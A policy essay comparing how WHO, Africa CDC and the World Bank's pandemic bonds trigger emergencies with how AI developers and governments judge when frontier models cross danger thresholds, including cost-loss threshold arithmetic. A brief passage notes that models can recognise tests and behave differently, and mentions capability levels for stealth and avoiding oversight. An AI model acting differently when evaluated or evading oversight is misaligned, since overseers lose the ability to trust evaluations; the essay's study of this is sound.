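The reviewers also considered calling Emergency Committees earlier. Governments had notified WHO of thousands of events since 2007, but only five had led to a committee. The reviewers feared that calling many more committees would cause "global fatigue" and cost too much. Frequent alerts could cause the same fatigue, although each would require governments to do less.

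The proposed criteria for an alert were vague. They listed seven factors, including the type of disease, its geographic spread and its potential to become a PHEIC, but set no thresholds. Another factor was the extent of political and media interest. This factor would have counted against an Ebola alert in the spring of 2014, when few people outside West Africa were paying attention.

Governments could not agree on an intermediate level of alert, and Burci and Quirin (2018) report that a five-year plan adopted after two years of consultation left it out. WHO did set up an advisory group on infectious hazards, and WHO's *Strategic and Technical Advisory Group for Infectious Hazards (STAG-IH) Terms of reference* (2018) quotes the 2016 recommendation, but WHO did not introduce the intermediate alert. Didier Houssin had presented the proposal in a set of slides (Houssin, 2016) before he chaired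 the COVID-19 committee, which asked for an intermediate level at both of its January 2020 meetings.

In 2021 another review committee listed the possible benefits and drawbacks of an alert (Wieler, 2021, *IHR Review Committee on the Functioning of the IHR*). Countries might report outbreaks sooner if an alert was less likely than a PHEIC to bring travel bans, and they could prepare in proportion to the risk. But nobody had settled who would decide on an alert or how it would differ from WHO's ordinary outbreak notices. An alert also wouldn't help if its only purpose was "to alert people", without clear measures and resources attached.

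A middle alert level can give officials an excuse to avoid the top one, as WHO's internal grade 2 may have done in 2014. When governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, they rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events below a PHEIC.

### A higher level and a regional one

The 2024 amendments instead added a level at the top, the pandemic emergency. This level would not have helped the committee that split in January 2020, whose members wanted something weaker than a PHEIC. Its main advantage is making a PHEIC sound less like the worst case. In May 2026 the Director-General could declare a PHEIC over Ebola and say in the same statement that it was not a pandemic emergency. In 2009 Chan had no comparable way to tell governments that a pandemic was real but moderate.

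So far the new level has few consequences of its own, because WHO's duty to help countries get vaccines already applies in a PHEIC. A separate Pandemic Agreement uses the same definitions, which should eventually give the new level more legal effect. Eleven countries, including the United States and Germany, have rejected the 2024 amendments, though seven of them did so because their parliaments had not yet approved the changes.

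The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) can declare a different kind of intermediate emergency that is limited to the continent. Its July 2022 statutes require it to consult the affected countries first. WHO ended its first mpox emergency in 2023, although the disease was still spreading in Africa. By the time Africa CDC declared an mpox emergency in August 2024, 13 countries had reported 17,541 cases and 517 deaths that year, according to Evaborhene. Cases were up 160% on the same period of 2023.

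The African Union then released US$10.4 million, and an agreement with the European Union and a manufacturer provided for 200,000 doses of vaccine. Evaborhene presents this as proof that the mechanism can raise resources quickly. But a regional declaration cannot make foreign suppliers treat an event as an emergency, and Evaborhene warns that Africa still depends on foreign manufacturers and governments for vaccines.

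A second certifier makes missed alarms less likely and false alarms more likely. If two certifiers each caught 70% of emergencies and raised an alarm in 5% of quiet periods, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 91% of emergencies but raise false alarms in nearly 10% of quiet periods. In practice, the second certifier would catch fewer additional emergencies, because both rely on much the same reports.

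### Publishing a probability

A certifier could also publish a probability and let others decide how to act on it. For example, WHO might announce a 15% chance that an outbreak will pass 1,000 confirmed cases within three months. The event and deadline have to be specific enough for anyone to check later whether the event happened, which isn't possible with a label like "high risk".

This would help because the people who use a declaration face different costs. The figures below are invented, and each threshold comes from the cost-loss rule.

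| User and precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital near the border** trains its staff | $50,000 | $2 million | 2.5% | Acts |
| **Health ministry** buys protective equipment | $3 million | $30 million | 10% | Acts |
| **Vaccine manufacturer** switches a production line | $20 million | $80 million | 25% | Waits |

No single threshold suits all three. If WHO declares at 10% and everyone responds, the manufacturer spends $20 million to prevent an average loss of $12 million. If WHO waits until 25%, the hospital saves $50,000 but faces an average loss of $300,000.

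Participants in experiments also made better use of probabilities than of plain advice. A certifier can give separate probabilities for separate questions. In June 2009, for example, WHO could have said that further spread was almost certain but a severe pandemic was unlikely, which might have prevented much of the confusion over phase 6.

Publishing each committee member's estimate would also show why members disagreed. In its statement of 23 January 2020, WHO said that members had "divergent views" but not how many were on each side. If they all put the chance of a global epidemic at around 40%, they disagreed about the effects of declaring an emergency. If their estimates ranged from 5% to 80%, they disagreed about the virus, and more data might have settled the matter.

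Laws and contracts still need a yes or a no. A vaccine contract could take effect when WHO's published probability passes 50%, but the number would work as a declaration, and manufacturers and governments would care a great deal whether WHO wrote 48% or 52%. A low number can also reassure people who ought to act. A minister may hear "15%" as "probably not" even if the ministry's own threshold is 10%.

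The accuracy of a certifier's probabilities is also hard to check when the events are rare. Suppose a certifier gives a 20% chance of disaster on nine occasions, and disaster follows on two of them. That is close to the forecast, but if the true chance had been 40% each time, two or fewer disasters would still have had a 23% chance of occurring.

The remedy is to give probabilities for many smaller events, such as whether each outbreak that a government reports will cross a border within a month. Reviewers could then use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, which is the average of

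(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating or playing down a danger therefore makes the expected score worse. But a good record on small outbreaks does not prove that a certifier can judge an unprecedented one.

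### Declaring provisionally

Under a provisional system, the certifier declares on early evidence, reviews the decision within days and lets the declaration lapse unless the review confirms it. This changes the effect of a split committee, which normally leaves things as they are and so, under the present rules, means no declaration. If the Director-General had been able to declare a provisional emergency on 23 January 2020, the meeting a week later would have confirmed it, and governments would have had formal recommendations a week sooner.

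The gain depends on how much of a declaration's cost can be avoided by ending it early. In the earlier example of a certifier waiting a week for a test, a full declaration cost C = 1, a week's delay added W = 5 to the harm, and the certifier should have declared at once only above 17%. Suppose that a provisional declaration costs s if it lapses after a week and the full C if the test confirms the emergency. It is then better than waiting if

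p > s / (s + W)

If a provisional declaration that lapses does a fifth as much harm as a full one, the threshold falls from 17% to about 4%. If it does as much harm, the threshold stays at 17%. It makes sense to attach only reversible measures to the provisional stage, such as putting laboratory staff on call. Culling a herd or cancelling a pilgrimage is not easy to reverse, and other governments may keep their trade bans after the declaration has lapsed.

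A threshold of 4% would produce many false alarms. The damage to credibility would depend on whether people saw a lapsed declaration as a mistake or as the system working normally. No study covered earlier tests this directly, though Mackie's advice to explain false alarms suggests that announcing a review date would help.

If a provisional declaration is reviewed before the decisive laboratory results arrive, it may lapse for lack of evidence even though the emergency is real. In 2026 the first Ebola samples from Ituri tested negative, and a review at that point might well have ended a provisional declaration two weeks before another laboratory found the virus.

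The opposite danger is that renewal becomes a habit. Recommendations under a PHEIC expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, but the PHEIC itself has no end date. When the Director-General declared a PHEIC in May 2026 before the Committee met, the declaration was provisional only in that experts reviewed it two days later. It would not have lapsed if they had disagreed.

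Emergency Committees have also found it hard to end emergencies. By 12 February 2020, when the committee for the Ebola epidemic in the Congo considered ending the PHEIC, WHO rated the global risk as low. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) records the committee's concern that ending it might harm the response by "diminishing focus". COVID-19 was still a PHEIC after the fourteenth meeting of its committee, according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023). The polio emergency declared in 2014 was still in force in early 2026.

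Some extensions of the COVID-19 emergencies were reasonable, since the disease was killing large numbers of people for most of that time. But extending an emergency to hold people's attention makes the next declaration less informative. An automatic end date does not prevent this by itself. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Requiring a different body to approve each renewal might work better, because that body would have no earlier decision of its own to defend.

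### Automatic triggers and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

An automatic trigger removes the certifier's discretion. The parties agree on numerical thresholds in advance, and someone checks whether the outbreak has reached them. The World Bank used this design for its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2016 after governments had been slow to pay for the Ebola response in West Africa.

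The facility had an insurance window worth up to US$425 million. Investors bought bonds and entered into related contracts called swaps. Donors covered regular payments to these investors, who stood to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions. A separate cash window let a steering body of donors grant money at its discretion.

World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payment, all of which had to be met:

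- at least 250 cases, with confirmed cases making up more than 20% of the total
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries

AIR Worldwide, a private risk-modelling firm, checked the conditions using WHO's data. The 12-week rule alone, counted from China's first report on 31 December 2019, prevented any payment before 24 March. The growth condition was met a week later. China was one of the eligible countries, so the sharp fall in its new cases probably offset faster growth elsewhere.

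| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| **30 January** | WHO declares a PHEIC |
| **31 March** | The outbreak first satisfies the growth condition |
| **16 April** | AIR Worldwide dates its report confirming this |
| **27 April** | The steering body divides US$195.84 million among 64 poor countries |
| **30 September** | The last of the money has reached them |

AIR Worldwide needed two weeks of data to confirm the growth, and then reported within three days. The conditions for payment caused most of the 11-week delay between the PHEIC and this report. When the outbreak met the conditions, the world's poorest countries had 4,653 known cases, only 0.62% of the global total. The World Bank cites this figure when discussing how early the payment was triggered. The low count suggests that the money was not too late for these countries, though they also had fewer tests to find cases.

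The US$195.8 million payment was the most the facility could give for a coronavirus. Under the contracts, a coronavirus could trigger payment of all of one US$150 million class, but only a sixth of another worth US$275 million. Investors in the bonds lost US$132.5 million, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), and the remaining US$63.3 million came from elsewhere in the facility. Each country received between US$1 million and US$15 million. Donors had paid US$107.2 million in premiums, so the insurance paid out more than it cost them, but only because a pandemic happened before it expired.

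The insurance window paid nothing for Ebola. The Congolese epidemic of 2018–20 killed more than 2,000 people, but the contract required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had only a few. The cash window paid US$11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018 and US$50 million for the 2018–20 epidemic. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility pays out additional US$30 million* (2019) reports that US$20 million of the larger sum came in February 2019 and US$30 million that August. Money could move within days once the steering body agreed, but the first US$20 million came six months after the government had announced the outbreak.

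*World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (Bretton Woods Project, 2020) cites critics who called the bond's payout criteria slow and complicated. The Ebola emergency of 2026 supports their criticism. When WHO declared it, laboratories had confirmed only about 3% of the Congo's reported cases, while the bond's coronavirus conditions required 20%. Uganda's outbreak ended with two deaths. Because the bond also required 20 deaths in a second country, Uganda's outbreak could not have triggered an insurance payout for the epidemic that killed thousands of people in neighbouring Congo.

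The conditions were strict because investors need terms that they can price and that nobody can manipulate, and because insurance is cheaper when it pays out less often. Strict conditions also protected the facility from the arguments about politics and motives that followed WHO's decisions in 2009 and 2014. In exchange, the World Bank accepted a trigger that would miss most emergencies and respond late to the rest. The money also could not help neighbouring countries prepare, because only countries that already had cases were eligible. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the facility the following April.

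Paying out pandemic insurance in stages would have reduced the delay. A small first payment could have followed the PHEIC on 30 January 2020, with larger ones depending on deaths and how fast the outbreak grew. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel proposed something similar in 2015, with WHO's risk assessments playing a central part in triggering payment. But the Director-General would then decide when investors lose their money, and would come under pressure from them as well as from governments.

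## How AI danger thresholds are judged today

The company that builds an AI system usually decides whether the system has become dangerous enough to need extra protection. The company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, even though crossing the threshold will cost it money. Outside evaluators check some of this work. In June 2026, the US government restricted models from two companies.

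### Who decides

Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists twelve companies with such a framework. The newest versions from the three best-known developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

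| Developer | Current version | Name for the danger level | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 3.4, July 2026 | Capability threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **OpenAI** | 2, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| **Google DeepMind** | 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Level | Internal governance bodies |

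Most of these thresholds describe a capability in words rather than set a score. Anthropic's first one, for example, is an AI that can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Deciding whether a model has crossed one is therefore a judgement, closer to WHO's decision on a PHEIC than to the World Bank's counts of cases and deaths.

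At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive must report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. They need both bodies' approval only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to ask whether the power to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target.

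Anthropic must obtain an outside review if its models cross the threshold for automating AI research and its public risk report leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism but cannot overrule the company. Anthropic calls this an experiment because no established organisations do such work.

Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require. In February 2026 it reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but tests done after the model's release persuaded it. Anthropic seems to have reached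 the right answer on weak evidence, and waiting to see whether a catastrophe followed would not have revealed that weakness.

### When a developer cannot rule the danger out

A developer can wait for proof that a model is dangerous before adding protections, or it can add them unless it has good evidence that the model is safe. If tests leave a 20% chance that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, only a developer who follows the second, "cannot rule it out" standard would add protections. That standard amounts to a low threshold under the cost-loss rule, although developers seldom attach a number to it.

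Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with protections from the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-3), including filters to block help with weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

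One reason was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%. The margin of error for each group was plus or minus 13 points. The result showed that the model helped people write better plans, but not whether they could carry them out.

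OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had begun to strengthen its safeguards in June, and it later cited those preparations as a precedent for its approach to the hacking abilities of its Astra models.

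These precautions were a small burden compared with the harm they were meant to prevent. Anthropic found in tests that an early version of its filters increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. That is a noticeable business cost, but even a small chance of preventing a biological attack could justify it.

Later tests didn't settle whether the danger had been real. When Anthropic (2026) revised its policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic backed also gave ambiguous results. Such a trial takes so long that developers have often released stronger models by the time it ends.

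The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the group without, about nine people across both groups. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The best estimate was that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

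The trial suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices less than the written plans had implied. But its range of possible effects includes a slight hindrance and a large benefit, so it doesn't show that the protections were unneeded. It also doesn't show that they were unjustified, because Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide before the results were available.

Activating protections early did not guarantee that they worked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had previously missed. Anthropic then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

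Acting on uncertainty also did little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic wrote in February that its doubts about whether models had crossed the thresholds made a weak case for asking the whole industry to act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy was to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. The new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from more ambitious recommendations for all developers, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but crossing a threshold no longer automatically stops development.

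### Alerts below the danger level

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", tests that it would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level of capability, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Each set of tests has an alert threshold below that level. A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests.

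The right distance between the alert threshold and the danger level depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that scores on a hacking test rise by 4 points a month, that the developer tests every three months, and that new protections take two months to build. A model that scores just below the alert threshold in one test will score 12 points higher in the next, and another 8 points higher by the time the protections are ready. The alert threshold must therefore be 20 points below the danger level. If progress doubles to 8 points a month and the threshold stays the same, a model can gain 24 points between tests and pass the danger level before anyone sees an alert.

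In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind said that the model had not reached the danger level but that a later version might within a few months, and that the company had sped up its work on protections. If no later version had reached that level, the false alarm would have done little harm, like a needless tornado watch. But Google DeepMind has also said that an alert may lead to a pause if the available protections prove inadequate, and a false alarm that led to a pause would do much more harm.

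Google DeepMind (2025) announced "tracked capability levels" in an April 2026 update to an earlier post. One covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to avoid oversight and understand its own circumstances. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the new levels an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. An early alert gives a company more time to act, but outsiders still cannot require it to act.

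### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on models it had not yet built. The threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has undergone "dramatic acceleration".

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic had observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, the combined improvement is ninefold, and at twice the rate it would be 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly account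 for a substantial part of the doubling, and continued progress must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the statements Anthropic made to investors before selling shares to the public. The table combines them with Anthropic's August risk report and METR's review.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| **14 August** | Anthropic says the early signs point to an acceleration by a factor of less than 2 |
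| **26 October** | It warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| **2 November** | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| **5 November** | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| **9 November** | Anthropic says that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
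| **10 November** | It tells investors that it has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress, but they show how much the answer depends on which is being assessed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low.

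Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold increase from a doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR, in its wider assessment, estimated recent progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric, there was an even chance that the true figure was above 2. On that evidence, a certifier who followed the "cannot rule it out" standard would have declared, but one who demanded proof would not have. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the private version.

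A good reason to let a forecast count is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is complete, so a certifier who waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so it would be hard to prove the declaration false from later events.

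Since February, Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The current policy took effect on 8 July, a week before the date at which METR judged the models. Anthropic (2026) publishes each version with the changes marked, which WHO did not do when it edited its description of a pandemic in 2009. But a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it will still arouse suspicion, even if the new wording is better.

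### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a scheme for developers to volunteer unreleased models for checking.

The government acted before that scheme was running. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable as the public version of Mythos and the order as a ban on foreigners using it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What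 Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked public access. The two accounts may describe the same restriction, since it is hard to keep foreigners off a public service without closing it to everyone.

Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. RANE warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Those are the main risks if the alarm was false.

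The public explanation for the withdrawal was general concern about security, much less than WHO published when it declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the government's actions an overreaction and its approval system opaque and "almost vibes-based". Axios likewise described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

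It is therefore hard to call the withdrawal either a false alarm or a true one. Calling it true would require knowing what the government feared the models could do and whether they could do it. The models' return after 19 days doesn't help much, because officials might have found that they had exaggerated the danger, Anthropic might have added protections that made the models safe enough to restore, or commercial or political pressure might have ended a restriction that was still needed.

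We also learn little from the lack of a known disaster during those 19 days, because most people who might have misused the models couldn't access them. A short withdrawal could have been justified even if the models were harmless, as long as officials had good evidence of danger on 12 June. The classified results might settle the question for the few people allowed to read them, but secret results can't build public confidence in the next withdrawal.

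### Where the tests go wrong

Some AI tests are now saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had reached this point by August 2026, according to the blog post on its risk report. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence.

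METR had the same difficulty because most of the tasks behind its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). A model that can do nearly all of them would get almost the same score whether it failed at ten-hour tasks or could do hundred-hour ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, to keep up with models' growing range. Such tasks are expensive to prepare because testers first have to find out how long skilled people need to do them.

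Open-ended work is also harder to mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Yet they keep improving quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Replacing a research team would require good judgement as well as good code, so a developer may declare too early if it looks only at tasks with checkable answers, or too late if it waits for a reliable test of judgement.

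Two honest companies could reach opposite decisions from identical test results if they apply different standards of proof. If a model gets top marks on every available test, a developer that must rule out the danger has to add protections, but one that waits for proof of danger may say that the tests were too easy to prove anything and add none.

Tests can also miss abilities a model already has. In 2024 Google's security researchers at Project Zero repeated some hacking tests that Meta had published. They gave GPT-4 Turbo tools that a human expert would use, such as a debugger and a way to run its own code, and let it reason at length. On one set of tests its score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum, although the model was unchanged. Anyone who relied on the first score would have badly underestimated the danger. A developer can guard against this by testing with the best available tools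 and leaving a safety margin, but it can't know which tools people will invent after release.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a reassuring result may not hold in ordinary use.

Written tests can also overstate the danger. Although models answer difficult biology questions and improve people's plans, novices in the laboratory trial gained little measurable advantage from them. Practical trials are more convincing, but developers can rarely finish one before they have to decide on a release.

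### The charge of crying wolf

Critics have accused AI companies of raising false alarms since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released only a small version at first, then larger ones in stages. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar was among those who accused OpenAI of hype and spreading fear. GPT-2 now seems weak, and people who doubt later warnings still cite it.

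OpenAI's defenders can point out that it presented the staged release as an experiment and didn't claim to know the model was dangerous. A company can release a model later but cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. The public lost little from the nine-month delay, so a modest probability of harm would have justified it.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 doesn't seem to explain why there was little misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University built and released a model of about the same size in August 2019, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed. The danger from GPT-2 was probably small, so the warning looks unneeded, though not obviously unreasonable given what OpenAI knew in February 2019.

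The later precautions over biology are weaker evidence for the charge. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that they had not established the danger, so a laboratory result that fails to show it doesn't contradict them. But "we cannot rule it out" easily becomes "the company says its AI can build bioweapons" when other people repeat it. If the danger then fails to appear, the public may wrongly remember the original statement as a false alarm. Publishing a probability would make this misunderstanding less likely.

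The critics' argument about financial incentives is stronger. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising that power, which may attract customers and investors. WHO had nothing comparable to gain from warning about Ebola. The public therefore has reason to trust a developer's warning less than the same warning from a disinterested evaluator.

A desire for publicity does not fully explain Anthropic's actions, though, because the filters refuse customers' requests and use extra computing. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, although a company seeking publicity would surely have made one. The decision appeared in the prospectus, where companies describe risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. This evidence makes a publicity stunt less likely, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's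 leaders were alarmed.

A list of false alarms also leaves out the times when experts underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's estimate of a doubling surprised many of them. Anthropic told investors that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened, so its record includes at least one alarm that it should have raised sooner.

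## How fast a certifier of AI triggers should declare

A certifier of AI triggers should decide how much evidence to demand mostly by what its declaration would set off. If the declaration leads only to more tests, a false alarm wastes some of the testers' time. If it halts training at every large developer, a false alarm could cost billions of dollars and make the developers less willing to stop next time.

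### Two triggers, two thresholds

Under the threshold formula, a certifier should declare when the probability of danger exceeds (C + K) / (L + K + M). Suppose an AI disaster would cause $100 billion in harm. Extra testing of one model would prevent a tenth of that on average, since testers might miss the danger or find it too late. A three-month halt at all large developers would prevent half. These and the other figures in the table are invented.

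| | Extra testing | Three-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| **C** (cost of the response) | $10 million | $15 billion |
| **L** (loss prevented) | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| **K** (credibility lost by a false alarm) | $10 million | $5 billion |
| **M** (credibility lost by a missed alarm) | $10 million | $5 billion |
| **Threshold** | 0.2% | 33% |

The certifier should therefore order tests at a 1-in-500 chance of danger, but order a halt only at a 1-in-3 chance. The threshold for testing stays low despite errors in the inputs. Even if testing prevented only $1 billion of harm, the threshold would be 1 in 50. With a threshold that low, testing every leading model would be simpler than waiting for a trigger.

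The threshold for a halt is much less stable.

| Change to the figures for a halt | Threshold |
|---|---|
| **The halt costs $5 billion** | 17% |
| **A false alarm costs no credibility** | 27% |
| **K is a quarter of L ($12.5 billion)** | 41% |
| **L is $500 billion and K stays at $5 billion** | 4% |
| **L is $500 billion and K stays at a tenth of L** | 12% |
| **L is $5 trillion and K stays at a tenth of L** | 9% |

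People who think an AI disaster might be irreversible put L very high. This would push the threshold towards zero if K were fixed, but K should grow with L. If one false halt led a tenth of developers to ignore the next one, the next halt would save about a tenth less, and the threshold would never fall below about 9%, however large L was. If there were only a one-in-five chance of another real danger, that floor would drop to about 2%. A disaster that nobody survived would make M irrelevant, because there would be no later declarations to ignore. K would still count, because after a false alarm everyone is still there to face the next real danger.

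Developers could estimate C from the revenue they would lose, but they would have a reason to exaggerate it. Nobody knows L, because no AI disaster of this size has happened and nobody has tried a general halt. During a halt, developers abroad might carry on, or companies might spend the three months preparing to train faster afterwards. K and M are guesses too, since the experiments on false alarms studied students and members of the public, not companies under orders to stop. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of disaster either, so even a certifier with a precise threshold might not know whether the chance was above it.

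### What waiting costs

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) during a delay of t months.

| Delay | Comparable to | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
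| **2 weeks** | One measurement by METR | 1.09 times |
| **6 weeks** | An extra round of confirmation | 1.3 times |
| **4.5 months** | WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014 | 2.4 times |
| **50 weeks** | WHO's delay over Ebola in 2018–19 | 9 times |

The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. On this trend, that would rise to about 35 hours after six weeks and about 64 hours after 4.5 months.

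An AI's capability, measured by its time horizon, could double without causing any extra harm, whereas twice as many cases in an Ebola epidemic means roughly twice as many deaths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job, because the tasks used to measure it are mostly about software and are much tidier than real work.

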